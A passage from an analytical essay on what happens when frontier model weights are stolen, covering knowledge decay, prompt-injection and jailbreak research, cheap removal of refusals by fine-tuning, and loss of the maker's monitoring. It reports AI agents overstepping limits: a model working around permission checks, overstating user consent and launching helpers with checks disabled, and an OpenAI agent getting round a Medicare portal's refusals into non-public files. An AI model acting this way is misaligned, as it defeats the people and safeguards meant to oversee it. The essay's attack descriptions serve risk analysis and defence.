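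Professional hosts have similar trouble. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that scores differed by up to 9.5 points on a hard maths competition and 4.8 on a combined quality measure. Some variation is harmless, since differently worded answers can be equally correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing only the code that relates each piece of text to earlier ones altered the output on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

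A model's maker can compare each new set-up with its own earlier results. A thief can do this only if the maker has published scores on tests that outsiders can run, and otherwise may not notice that the model is performing below its best. Serving software also needs upkeep. Of the 200 serving programs and services that Pape and colleagues catalogued in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without a change to their main code. This matters little unless the operator has to move to new chips.

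### How quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. But according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), one model can have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training, and the date its maker gives can be wrong by months or even years.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) contains the best long series of accuracy measurements. Dai, Teehan and Ren generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and asked models to predict each outcome. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 per cent at the start of the period to 50.7 per cent at the end, where guessing would score 50. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The rate of decline varied a lot between models. GPT-4's multiple-choice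 accuracy fell by about 4 per cent a year before its training cutoff and about 19 per cent a year after it, while GPT-3.5's barely changed. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a current frontier model's accuracy would change over time.

Accuracy often starts to fall before the training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines declined roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. People keep writing about an event or a guideline for years, so training data probably contains much less about its last months than about earlier periods. Even a newly stolen model would therefore be weak on the most recent topics. *TiEBe* (2025) found a more abrupt pattern for world events, with stable accuracy for 2015–2022 and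 a marked drop for 2023–2025, when the models' training data ran out.

Part of the measured decline comes from how researchers write the questions. In *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 did 1.04 points worse on events after its cutoff when the questions used the original wording of dated news summaries. When another model reworded the same questions, GPT-4 did 2.81 points better on the later events. Two other models still did worse on later events after the rewording, but by less. A model that remembers the exact text of an old page probably looks better informed about the past than it is, which makes it seem to age faster.

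An out-of-date model can also reject true information because the information is new. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked models to spot made-up references in academic papers. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 28 per cent of genuine references from 2024 and earlier, 28 percentage points less than GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is about 11 months earlier. GPT-5.4 may simply be a better model, so the later cutoff may not explain the whole difference.

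### Code written for old libraries

Programmers use libraries of ready-made code, which they call through commands known as APIs. When a library's developers rename a command or change its inputs, a model that learned the old version writes code that fails. *RustEvo^2* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) turned 588 such changes in the programming language Rust and its libraries into tasks with automatic tests. Without a description of the change, five models solved 56.1 per cent of tasks based on changes made before their training cutoffs and 32.5 per cent of those based on later changes.

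The later changes might simply have been harder. *LibEvoBench* (2026) provides a better check because it sorts library releases by their distance from each model's own cutoff and compares changed APIs with unchanged ones. Scores on changed APIs fell 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged APIs stayed flat. This suggests that a model's skills last as long as their subject stays the same, so a stolen model's ability in a field such as established mathematics should hardly age.

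Models also make library-version errors unrelated to ageing. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 problems that each required a particular library version, mostly from years that their training data covered. The leading models solved only 48 to 51 per cent. Feeding error messages from failed attempts back to the models raised success rates by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and any operator able to run the code could do the same.

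### How much search and documentation restore

An operator can give a model recent information without touching its weights, by putting documents into the text it reads. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, measured how much this helps with 200 questions on events of November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from news articles, and a human checked them. The team tested each model without internet access and with a search tool of their own that allowed up to five searches and five page visits:

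| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking (open-weight) | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The team designed the questions so that memory alone would not be enough to answer them, so the low scores without search don't show how fast models age. On FreshQA, an older test of general facts, some of which change over time, GPT-5.2 got 72.2 per cent without search.

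The results with search favour a thief. The best score in the table belongs to an open-weight model using a tool the team built on top of a commercial search service. The makers' own search tools gave mixed results. OpenAI's raised GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent, while Anthropic's left Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 40 per cent, although the researchers couldn't control how many searches those tools made. Connecting a model to a tool takes some care, however. Kimi K2 Thinking formatted its search requests incorrectly in 44 per cent of cases.

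Documentation restores less when a model writes code. Liang and colleagues raised success on changes after the cutoff from 34.9 to 48.4 per cent by having a program look up the relevant documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly older or small ones, on 270 changes to Python libraries. Among answers that at least tried to use the new version, 42.55 per cent ran when the models were given a short note of the change, and 66.36 per cent ran when they were given full documentation. Even with the correct instructions, the models sometimes fell back on what they had learned in training.

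The kind of documentation matters too. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small coding model on 1,670 tasks it had failed three times without help. The model solved 71.4 per cent of them with full documentation, 67.2 per cent with worked examples alone, and 3.2 per cent with only a plain description of how the command behaves. It did worse when it had to work from search results, even when the right page was among them. Fine-tuning on other APIs helped the model use documentation but did little without it. A frontier model would probably do better.

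All of this requires the operator to have current documents. A thief who kept a stolen model offline to avoid discovery would have to work from an archive, which would also go out of date. When Dai and colleagues gave models a news archive that stopped at a fixed date, accuracy dropped noticeably right after that date.

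## Do new attacks build up against a model that never changes?

Unpatched software becomes more dangerous to run over time because attackers learn more about its flaws. Stolen weights also stay the same while attackers learn, but attackers learn about a model's flaws differently, and an operator has different ways of dealing with them.

### How a patch exposes computers that lack it

When a vendor patches a flaw, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. They then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, and look for computers that don't have the patch. Publishing a patch therefore puts everyone who doesn't install it at greater risk.

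Writing an exploit for a newly patched flaw used to take skilled people weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files for ransom in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's own models 21 security patches for the core of Windows, along with what an attacker would have had on the day of release. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The test did not include finding targets or avoiding detection, which a real attacker would also have to do.

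Most organisations patch far more slowly than that. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, citing an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on an American government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), which covers the same report, attributes 31 per cent of the incidents Verizon analysed to software flaws and 13 per cent to stolen passwords. Someone who runs a pirated program with updates turned off never installs the patch.

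### Changing weights instead of correcting code

A flaw in a model is a kind of input that makes it misbehave. A jailbreak is an input, normally written by the user, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes.

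Programmers can't remove a weakness by editing the weights directly, because each weight contributes to a huge number of unrelated answers. The maker has to train the model further on examples of the attack, and this often fails to stop attacks that look different. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing models with planted backdoors, warns that fine-tuning tends to suppress the one reported case and leave the cause in place.

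The closest thing to a software patch is an add-on. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes that a vendor send customers a small table of trained numbers $P$, which the serving software places in front of every input. Training picks the $P$ that gives the smallest error on a set of examples while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \mathcal{L}(P; \mathcal{D}, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The safer model that guides the training can come from a different developer, so a thief could probably build such an add-on alone, though it would steer the model without removing the weakness.

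Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that people who have only a model's weights can make small changes to it but depend on the developer for substantial fixes, because they lack the training data. With open-source software, anyone who understands a bug can fix it. Their argument is right about rebuilding a model or changing its design, but hardening a model against attacks depends less on the original data than on computing power and a supply of good attacks.

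In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacking model by having it play against several defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. Training the attacker took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

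A stolen frontier model would give a thief a good starting point for training an attacking model, since OpenAI began with the weights of GPT-5.5. The thief would also need computing power, a large collection of realistic tasks in which to stage the attacks, and substitutes for the ordinary training tasks that OpenAI mixed in to keep its attacking model good at other things.

In one test, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training worked on some older GPT-5 models up to nearly twice as often as on newer ones. OpenAI was testing its own product, but *JailMeter* (2026), an independent study, also found that jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models. It tried 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series. An operator with a frozen copy does not get these improvements.

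New model versions are less dependable than software patches, though. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from its successor, Fable 5. The next small update, Fable 5.1, gave 1,282 harmful answers even though it was tested on half as many families of attack. On that measure, an operator stuck with Fable 5 would have been better off than one who updated.

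Attackers also learn much less from a new model than from a software patch. Further training changes many weights slightly, so comparing two files would not show which attack the maker had blocked, and makers of closed models don't publish the files anyway. Attackers instead have to try inputs and see what works. As long as the maker sells access to the model, anyone can do this on the original and use the results against the thief's copy. The maker can do it best, because it has the same weights and can test as many inputs as it likes. In principle, it could help an intelligence service write text that would work as an attack when the thief's copy processes it.

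### Jailbreaks matter to few thieves

A thief who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to worry about jailbreaks. They matter only if the thief sets rules for other people who use the model, as a government might if it offered a stolen model to the public with political topics blocked. Such an operator would probably put a filter in front of the model.

Jailbreak filters go out of date if they are not retrained. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A filter trained only on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining a filter every week on its own judgements, with no further human labelling, cut the share it missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

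This is a direct measurement of attacks building up against something frozen, though it was a filter and the data are old. Piet and colleagues also assumed that the people writing jailbreaks were not trying to get round the filter, so an attacker who was trying would do better. A thief could afford weekly retraining, but it needs a steady flow of requests to learn from. A small, secretive operator doesn't have the flow that a maker with millions of users has, so it is in much the same position as an airline that sees only its own faults.

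### Prompt injection and the operator's tools

An operator that uses a stolen model to solve engineering problems from its own files faces little risk from prompt injection. The risk rises when the model reads text written by strangers and has tools, such as commands for sending messages or editing files. A spy agency that used a stolen model to sort intercepted email, for example, would give it text written by the agency's adversaries.

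*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make a model do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. Across 13 models, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

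If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$, the rate for the most resistant model, this gives about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and 92 per cent after 500. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers reuse ideas and some targets are harder than others. The contestants also saw more of the conversation than a real attacker usually would. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The contest lasted about three weeks, which is too short to show how a model fares over years.

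### What adaptive attackers do to published defences

Many defences look strong because their designers tested them only on a fixed list of old attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the defence does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team partly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original success rates reported for most of them were near zero.

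Two defences that relied on carefully arranged prompts let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of four filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. On a subset of the tests, automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human contestants between them broke every case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and, for the filters, let the search see how confident the filter was. Many real attackers would have less computing power and less information.

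Newer models of 2026 resist old attacks well but remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on web-browsing tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49 to 4 per cent of tasks. When an attacker could revise them in up to 64 attempts per task, they worked on 31 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent for the other five.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens to a model that stays the same while its attackers improve. The Google DeepMind researchers had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and looking at each other's best attempts. They ran the attack with several increasingly capable attacking models against the same set of defending models. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the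 defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
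| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash's resistance fell from 79 per cent of scenarios to 31 per cent, though its weights did not change. Most of the drop came with the strongest attacker, and the smaller steps between the Flash models made little difference. A frozen model's resistance may therefore hold for a while and then fall sharply when much better attackers arrive. The team ran the Gemini models without Google's external defences, which is roughly how a thief would have to run them.

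The results overstate the practical danger in one respect. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. A model tricked into this might still refuse to delete files.

The same experiments give the best evidence that attackers' knowledge accumulates. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with an empty list of strategies that it could not add to, and the defender resisted 35 per cent of scenarios. In another run, the attackers added each new strategy that worked to the list, and the defender resisted only 5 per cent. Lessons from one success helped with the next, even though each scenario had a different goal. However, a list prepared earlier from attacks on an older Gemini model hardly helped the strongest attacker, though it cut resistance to a weaker one from 91 to 73 per cent.

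A capable attacker can therefore work out new attacks on a model within a few hundred attempts, whether or not anyone has published attacks on it. This weakens the comparison with old software, which is dangerous largely because the public stock of known flaws keeps growing. For weights, the attacker's skill probably matters more than the model's age.

It also means that operators of today's leading open-weight models have little resistance to lose. Kimi K3 resisted 1 per cent of scenarios in the full test, and its successors might do no better. A thief who stole a model like Gemini 4 Argon would start with much better protection than any downloadable model has, but that protection would erode without the maker's next round of training.

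### Break-ins to model servers

Attackers can exploit flaws in the software that serves a model just as they can in pirated software. The weights make no difference, because the attack targets the program that loads them or the computer it runs on. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, from October 2026, describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scouting, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for configuration files, so the count is weak evidence of how many real servers were compromised.

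One group sent the decoy complete instructions for an AI agent, directing the hijacked model to look for new victims, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining programs, for up to 100,000 steps without a human's approval. The server's owner would have paid for the computing. Such groups look for model servers left open to the internet, company gateways to paid AI accounts and hastily built test systems. A single scanner can find many of these because most AI tools accept requests in the same format.

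A thief who put a stolen model on the open internet would face the same scanners, and an intruder who got far enough into the server could copy the weights again. The thief can avoid most of this by keeping the server off the internet or behind a login, as any careful company would. Such mistakes therefore depend more on the operator's competence than on the lack of support from the model's maker.

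The lack of updates is a problem mainly for a thief who copied the maker's private serving program, since nobody outside the maker will get fixes for it. But attackers don't get the fixes either, so they can't find the flaws by comparing versions. They would have to get a copy of the program and search it from scratch, which AI models are making easier.

### What a thief can do without the maker

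Ordinary system administrators can keep public serving software up to date, but fine-tuning the stolen model to resist prompt injection is much harder to do well. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of known attacks did not protect models against new ones, and they considered it necessary to generate new attacks during training. OpenAI later did this on a large scale. A state laboratory could attempt it too, but a criminal group would probably end up with a model that resisted few attacks beyond those used in training.

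Filters are easy to add and stop crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still recommend filters as one part of a defence. Filters work better on narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could make a model disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds, while an output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

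An operator can also limit what the model's tools may do. A separate program checks each action against rules and blocks any that break them, such as a payment to an account not on an approved list. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but the forbidden action doesn't happen. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent. In a simulated workplace chat, attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time without protection. With Progent, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time on average across three applications. The paper describes its comparison with other defences as "suggestive, not conclusive" because it tested only one hand-written adaptive attack.

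These rules sit outside the weights, so a thief can write and update them without knowing how the maker trained the model. They make the model somewhat less useful, because a rule against emailing strangers also blocks emails the operator wants to send to them. They also can't stop an injection that only changes what the model tells its operator. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers who wanted a false answer from GPT-5.5 succeeded on 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 29 per cent when they wanted it to change something in an application. For the spy agency sorting intercepted email, a false summary could do more harm than a deleted file.

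## What does a thief lose without the maker's safeguards and knowledge?

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the maker's external safeguards, internal test results, notes on the model's known faults, or reports of failures from customers and other companies. Losing this kind of support hurts an embargoed airline. A thief would also be worse off without some of the information, but might be glad not to have the safeguards.

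### What stays with the maker

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, limit each customer's requests, close accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June 2026 launch and later restored it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else holds.

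More often, a maker acts against particular accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

A thief loses less information than one might expect, because makers publish a lot of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and lists many faults. For example, the model is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to make false claims that it judges fairly harmless. It is also less likely than Mythos 5 to leave a factual question unanswered, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A thief could read all this but would lack the training data and tools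 that Anthropic would use to correct the faults.

Customers and researchers will keep finding faults in the model and publishing some of them, at least until the maker retires it and people stop testing it. A thief can read these reports too.

Airlines also learn from failures elsewhere, through airworthiness directives and the maker's bulletins. AI has no comparable system. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. A trusted system for sharing incident reports between AI developers, industry and government ranked second in importance. A thief therefore loses less here than an embargoed airline does, because AI developers themselves hear about each other's failures haphazardly.

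### One set of weights, two products

In September 2026 Anthropic released two products with identical weights, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations that need help with cybersecurity or the life sciences. At launch, only a set of American organisations could use it.

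The difference between the products therefore lies entirely outside the weights. In cybersecurity, a small detector called a probe reads the numbers that pass between the model's layers and flags any conversation that seems to involve hacking. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1 on most of Anthropic's services.

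With these safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of Firefox. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the figure overstates what the model could do to a real user. Anthropic gives no matching figure for Fable 5.1 because the safeguards were triggered on every cyber test and Anthropic expects the result to be nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, failed to get a working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone after about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. With the help of a weaker model, it got one working exploit over four sessions.

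External safeguards can fail too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general jailbreak of the model in a short early test. But someone who finds a jailbreak can lose it when the maker updates the safeguards or closes the account. A thief with the weights would have the abilities of Mythos 5.1 permanently and face fewer restrictions than vetted customers, who are still subject to the safeguards in other areas.

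The stolen model might even do ordinary work better than the public product. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Both models have the same weights, so Fable's safeguards probably account for most of the gap by passing some tasks to a weaker model.

Much of the protection against openly harmful requests, however, is in the weights. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages, without probes or monitoring. The model alone gave a harmful answer 5.33 per cent of the time. Adding the standing written instructions that come before every conversation on the claude.ai website cut that to 0.47 per cent. A thief could easily write similar instructions but has little reason to.

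A thief would get a model that refuses most openly harmful requests but readily does the kind of exploit work a vetted security researcher might ask for. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which it uses in testing. A thief who took that version would have nothing to remove, so a maker has to guard its test versions at least as closely as the one it sells.

### How cheaply trained-in safeguards come off

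A thief with the ordinary version can fine-tune the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a well-known study, first published in October 2023, in which ten harmful training examples were enough to undermine a model's safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain cite another study in which undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023, cost under $200 in computing. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to undermine safeguards.

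These figures come from models much smaller than today's frontier models. Kimi K3's weights take up about eleven times as much space as those of Llama 2-Chat 70B. If the cost grew in proportion to file size, $200 would become roughly $2,000. This is a crude estimate, and the work also takes skilled people and suitable equipment. But the estimate suggests that removing the safeguards would cost far less than the server needed to run the model.

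People have removed the refusals from open-weight models many times. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models, and the count does not show how well they work. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

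Removing the refusals gives a thief access to abilities the model already had. The benefit appears to be greater for larger models, since a 2025 study found that the gap in dangerous abilities between intact and stripped models widened as the models grew. But nobody has tested the stripped model. The maker's published results describe the original, and Toh and Jain argue that little can be learned from them about altered versions. Fine-tuning away the refusals could also have damaged something else, and the thief would have to run its own tests to find out.

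Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. The 2023 study found that training on ordinary, harmless data weakened them. This would matter to a government that adapted a stolen model for public use and wanted to keep some of its refusals.

Gomes argues that the 2023 result weakens the case for restricting open-weight models, because closed models with a fine-tuning service have the same flaw. But a company that sells fine-tuning can take an altered model offline, while nobody can do that to a model on a thief's server.

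### Safeguards built to resist removal

Developers of open-weight models have the strongest reason to build safeguards that last, since they cannot add external ones later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods of making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. The overview is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

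"Unlearning" is further training meant to make a model forget dangerous material, but it seems to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Researchers recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning leading unlearned models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. Other teams train a model so that removing its safeguards takes as much work as retraining much of it. Tse and colleagues consider this promising but unproven, and they warn that tests of such safeguards can make them look more durable than they are.

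The most durable safeguard so far is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Several studies from 2025 found that models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models corrected afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for refusals but too sweeping for filtered data, because fine-tuning cannot easily bring back something the model never learned. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

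Filtering training data would do little to limit many stolen closed models, because their makers have a commercial reason not to do it. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to biologists and security researchers for the very abilities it blocks in Fable 5.1, so those abilities have to be in the weights. Researchers have tried separating chosen abilities into modules that a developer can hold back when it releases a model, but so far this has worked only on small models. A closed developer could perhaps keep such a module on a different system, so that a thief would have to break into both.

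### Why the aircraft comparison reverses

An aircraft maker's safety support protects the airline that pays for it, along with the passengers and crew. Russian airlines pay middlemen for parts because flying without them is dangerous and expensive for the airlines. The external safeguards on Fable 5.1 mostly protect other people from the customer. A criminal who stole the weights would have no reason to buy Anthropic's hacking filters, and would probably spend money to remove the refusals left in the model. Losing the maker's safeguards can therefore make a stolen model more useful to the thief and more dangerous to everyone else, whereas losing the maker's support can ground an aircraft.

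People with good intentions sometimes want fewer safeguards too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading closed models. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. For the same reason, an intelligence agency might want a stolen model for defensive work.

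A thief would lose the maker's oversight, some of which protects the operator. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check or a safety filter, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent, or 100 in a million, of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

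A thief could set up its own monitoring by having one copy of the model check another's work, and the system card describes what to look for. An operator who sees a stolen model as free labour may not bother. That operator is in a similar position to an embargoed airline, because its own files and systems are at risk. But losing the maker's monitoring is a much less certain loss than losing the supply of engine parts, because the thief can build a substitute.

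### Open-weight models as the nearest real test

Nobody can study how a thief runs a stolen frontier model, but many people run open-weight models without the maker's oversight. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, many of them adapted from others. The makers of open-weight models cannot see who uses the copies or trace misuse to its source. The makers can publish a better version, but existing users get it only if they choose to install it.

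This is good evidence that a model can work without its maker and that its refusals are easy to remove. It is weaker evidence about how a thief would manage, because open-weight models come with help that a stolen one lacks. Their makers normally publish instructions for running them, test results and a technical report, and their users can ask questions in public, share fixes and hire consultants. A thief can read some of what a closed model's maker publishes about its behaviour, but asking strangers for help with the model's private files could reveal the theft.

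People disagree about whether openness makes models safer. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open-weight models let more people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Tse and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Mindgard's experience with Kimi K2.6 suggests that this limit is real. Mindgard broke the model's safeguards within a week, got detailed instructions for weapons out of it, and told Moonshot AI, but had received no reply when CBS News reported the story.

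An open-weight developer also knows before release that it will lose control of the model. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for a model they intend to publish than for one they will host, because a host's controls reduce some of the risk. A thief can run a stolen model without the controls its maker relied on. In this respect a stolen closed model could be more dangerous than an open-weight model of equal ability, because its maker never prepared it for use without external safeguards.

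The open-weight record provides much less evidence about harm. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write a computer virus does not report it, and the maker has no logs to check. The small number of known disasters could mean that misuse is rare or that nobody has traced it. The best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones, so even a complete record would not show what people might do with stolen frontier weights. Moonshot AI, for example, says that its own Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

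### Who is harmed and who notices

A crash destroys the airline's aircraft and often kills its passengers and staff. Investigators look for the cause, journalists report it, and outsiders count accidents even where the government would like to hide them. Other airlines that fly the same type learn what went wrong, and an airline cut off from the manufacturer still hears about most of this.

A model can do harm without its operator suffering or even knowing. In the clearest example so far, the model had not been stolen and its maker had all its own records. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working through a task with software tools, got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the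 portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got round the restrictions, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the portal held no individual patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account, the company was doing this review because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, it might have found the Medicare intrusion later or not at all.

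Australia found out even later. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it took a month to notify Australia after discovering the breach because it was checking the facts. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's own systems had not detected the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why. Three other government websites may have been affected.

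This is a single case, and the damage seems to have been small. A larger or clumsier intrusion might have set off an alarm. But the victim learned of this one only because the operator kept records, reviewed them and decided to report the intrusion. A thief might keep no records, would have little reason to review them, and could not report an intrusion without admitting to the theft.

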